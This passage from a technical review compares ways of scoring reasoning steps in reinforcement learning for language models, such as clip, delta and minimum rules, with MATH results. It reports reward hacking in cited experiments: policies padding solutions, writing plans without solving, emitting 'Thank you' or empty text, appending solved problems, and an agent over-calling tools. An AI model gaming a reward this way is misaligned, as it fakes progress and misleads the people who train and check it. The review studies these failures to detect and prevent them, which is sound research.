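Gao and colleagues then proposed two rules that put an upper limit on the total. The clip rule subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $r_k$ and sets any positive result to zero:

$$\tilde r_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.2 gets −0.7, so padding a solution with extra steps no longer raises its total reward. However, the rule can favour solutions with fewer steps. Twenty careful steps that score 0.85 each lose 1.0 in total, while a single step with that score loses 0.05.

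The delta rule gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the reward for the answer. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, their rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.8. These add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the other scores cancel.

The delta rule's total therefore differs from the reward for the answer by between 0 and 1. By the bound, the best policy for that total loses at most 1 point of reward. If a correct answer is worth 5 points, that loss is at most 20 percentage points of accuracy.

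But training with the delta rule doesn't quite maximise this total, because the reward for a step depends on the step after it. Gao and colleagues show that the rewards from step $k$ onward add up to $r_k$ plus the reward for the answer. Each step's update therefore favours a high score for that step, even though scores after the first don't affect the total. Suppose one possible step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 60 per cent of the time, while another scores 0.5 and succeeds 65 per cent of the time. With 5 points for a correct answer, the rewards from that step onward add up to 3.9 and 3.75 on average, so the update favours the less successful step.

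The same calculation shows that an incentive to pad remains. If the chance of a correct answer is the same, a filler step that scores 0.9 has a later total 0.9 higher than that of finishing immediately. Applying the clip rule first removes this incentive, because clipped scores are never positive.

Taking the differences in the other direction, as in potential-based shaping, would preserve the outcome reward exactly. Each step would get its own score minus the previous step's score, and the last score would be subtracted at the end, so the process scores would serve only as a baseline.

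The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH after training, both when the model always chose its most likely token and when it sampled its answers.

| Reward added to the reward for a correct answer | Most likely token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Sum of step scores, after one pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
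| Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Clip, then delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Both rules prevented the collapse, but they added little to training on correct answers alone. Across all six models that Gao and colleagues trained, clip and delta together raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points when answers were sampled. When the most likely token was chosen at each step, the change ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points. The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.65 points.

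### The minimum rule

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a similar collapse and proposed a different remedy. When people use a process reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues made this the training objective, so a solution's value is its lowest step score.

One response from the training runs shows why summing the step scores failed. It had three steps of planning, then six steps of working, some of them wrong. Adding up the scores from each step to the end gave 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the planning steps and a negative total for every working step. An update based on these sums made planning more likely and working less likely, and the model learned to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it. Training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the average score on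 five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training.

To put nearly all the weight on the worst step, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a factor that grows as the score falls:

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{e^{-r_i/h}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/h}}\;r_i$$

They set $h$ to 0.1. As $h$ approaches zero, the total approaches the lowest score. Adding good steps can't raise that minimum, so padding has no benefit.

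This rule replaces the total with a new one and then divides it. The division is not causal, because each factor depends on the whole solution, and with positive scores it can push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the first step scores 0.3 and the model chooses between a final step that scores 0.5 and one that scores 0.2. The first option has the higher minimum (0.3 rather than 0.2), but its final step gets a reward of 0.06, while the second option's gets 0.15, so the update favours the weaker step. The rule still correctly penalises a step with a clearly negative score.

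Training lasted much longer with the minimum rule than with sums. The best saved version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3 on the five benchmarks when trained only on process rewards, and 48.3 when trained only on checked answers. But training on process rewards alone failed at around update 270, when process rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so the high scores it gave such openings could not take into account that no solution would follow.

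This reward model had the highest average score on ProcessBench of the models compared, 57.5 out of 100. But ProcessBench does not measure how a model scores a response that contains no solution.

Adding checked answers for a tenth of the training problems prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3. The 5-point improvement over checked answers alone is less certain than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. Accuracy on that test rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent.

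Rewards based on checking the answer can also reinforce the wrong behavior. In another run with both kinds of reward, the policy started to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The verifier accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Exploits in later experiments

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried several ways to use step scores and found that the policy exploited each one differently. One reward gave 40 per cent of its weight to the fraction of correct steps, and the policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one has a fraction of 0.75, and splitting each correct step into ten raises it to 0.97. Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the policy responded by putting the whole solution into a single step.

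Errors also occurred when the reward was not divided. When the whole solution received a single score, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem it had already solved. The reward model evaluated that problem instead and gave a perfect score, until the researchers required a fixed format with only one answer. In another run, the policy was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and after 150 updates it was giving identical wrong answers.

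The table compares the totals that the different rules produce, leaving aside any reward for a correct answer.

| Rule for step scores | Total over a solution | Reported exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Grows with the number of steps | Meaningless steps, plans without solutions |
| Clip | Zero or less | None |
| Delta | Score of the first step | None |
| Minimum | Lowest score | Empty or irrelevant responses |
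| Fraction of correct steps | Between 0 and 1 | Splitting steps |
| Differences, with the last score subtracted at the end | Zero | Not tested in these experiments |

Only the last rule leaves the reward for the answer unchanged in every episode.

Learned scores can still be useful. Rahman and colleagues found that training with a reward model that wrote out an assessment of each step before giving a single verdict produced a better policy than training with rewards based on checking answers. The policy averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9, and led on all six, although its lead on each of the two AIME tests was a single problem. Every token received the same credit from the verdict, so the result is evidence for improving the score but not for dividing it more finely among tokens.

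Limiting the total doesn't help if the score is wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only process rewards. With one reward model, which scored a solution by its last step, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. With another reward model and the minimum rule, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no error.

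Tiwari and colleagues reworded the first policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, to find out what it had learned. The average reward on problems from the following year fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model. About 43 per cent of the gain over the untrained model therefore came from style. The rest survived rewording but did not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed low. This was a severe test, because the problems were so hard for the small model that it had few correct solutions to learn from.

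Similar failures have appeared outside mathematics. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), an agent trained to edit videos received an extra reward for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage. After update 30, this reward kept rising while the reward for the finished task fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. Reducing the weight of the extra reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented most of the damage. The average score on the first three types of task was then 0.568, close to the 0.559 from training on the outcome alone.

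*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to judge responses and received a process reward when its critiques resembled human ones. In long training runs, the model repeated the same critique many times, and its process reward rose while its verdicts got worse.

### Does redistribution make overoptimization worse?

Overoptimization is the point in training at which a higher proxy score no longer means better results. The standard way to measure it comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They trained policies on one reward model and scored them with a better one that stood in for human judgment, then plotted both scores against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. According to Tiwari and colleagues, larger reward models delayed the decline in true quality but didn't prevent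 it.

The same test would show how redistribution changes the effect of a flawed score. Two policies would train on the same reward model, one with the whole score at the end and one with the redistributed score, and a better judge would compare them at equal KL divergence. If redistribution only speeds up learning, both policies should follow roughly the same curve, and the redistributed one should start to decline after fewer updates. A lower curve for the redistributed policy would mean that errors in dividing the score do additional harm.

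No one seems to have published such a test of redistributed rewards. The ABC experiments compared policies at matched KL divergence but had no separate judge. Nikulkov had one but did not use prefix scores as rewards. *RED* used GPT-4 and people as judges but did not match the policies by KL divergence. In some cases its reward score rose without a clear gain in GPT-4's judgment, which could be an early sign of overoptimization, but the samples were small.

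Until someone runs this test, the number of updates is a poor guide to when to stop training. If a developer switches to redistributed rewards and keeps the same number of updates, the trained model may end up much further from the reference model.

### Do token rewards reveal errors or hide them?

Nikulkov argues that good token rewards help developers find faults in a reward model. For example, a reward model for safety should lower its score when a response becomes unsafe, so a rise at that point would reveal a problem. In one of his tests, the prompt asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response gave eleven. The score dropped when the response went past the tenth.

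Token rewards could also reveal the useless offer of help in the earlier example. A developer would see a reward of 0.5 at the same phrase in one response after another, whereas ordinary variation between responses would hide that 0.5 in the total scores.

Token rewards can reveal a reward model's error only if the prefix scores are reliable. With an ordinary reward model, the jumps in score from one token to the next would hide an error of 0.5. An odd token reward also doesn't show whether the total is wrong or only its division. A sensible division isn't evidence that the total is right either, because the reward can go to exactly the sentence that raised the score even if that sentence shouldn't have raised it.

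Dense rewards can make failing training look successful because the average reward keeps rising. Researchers noticed the failures in the experiments above because they also tracked a separate measure of success. Cheng and colleagues recorded whether answers were correct, even in runs that didn't train on this information, and Tiwari and colleagues tracked accuracy in the same way. Token rewards are more useful for locating a suspected error than for detecting one.

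Zhang treats the scores of critics and process reward models as proxies unless researchers have calibrated them against actual continuations. Of the 42 methods he read closely, 32 were designed for settings where intermediate steps are hard to check. Calibration takes a lot of computation, but a developer can do it at a few selected points. If a process score rises by 0.3 over one step, for example, the developer can sample 100 continuations from just before the step and 100 from just after it. The difference in success rates then has a standard error of at most 0.07, which is small enough to show whether the step improved the chance of a correct answer by that much.
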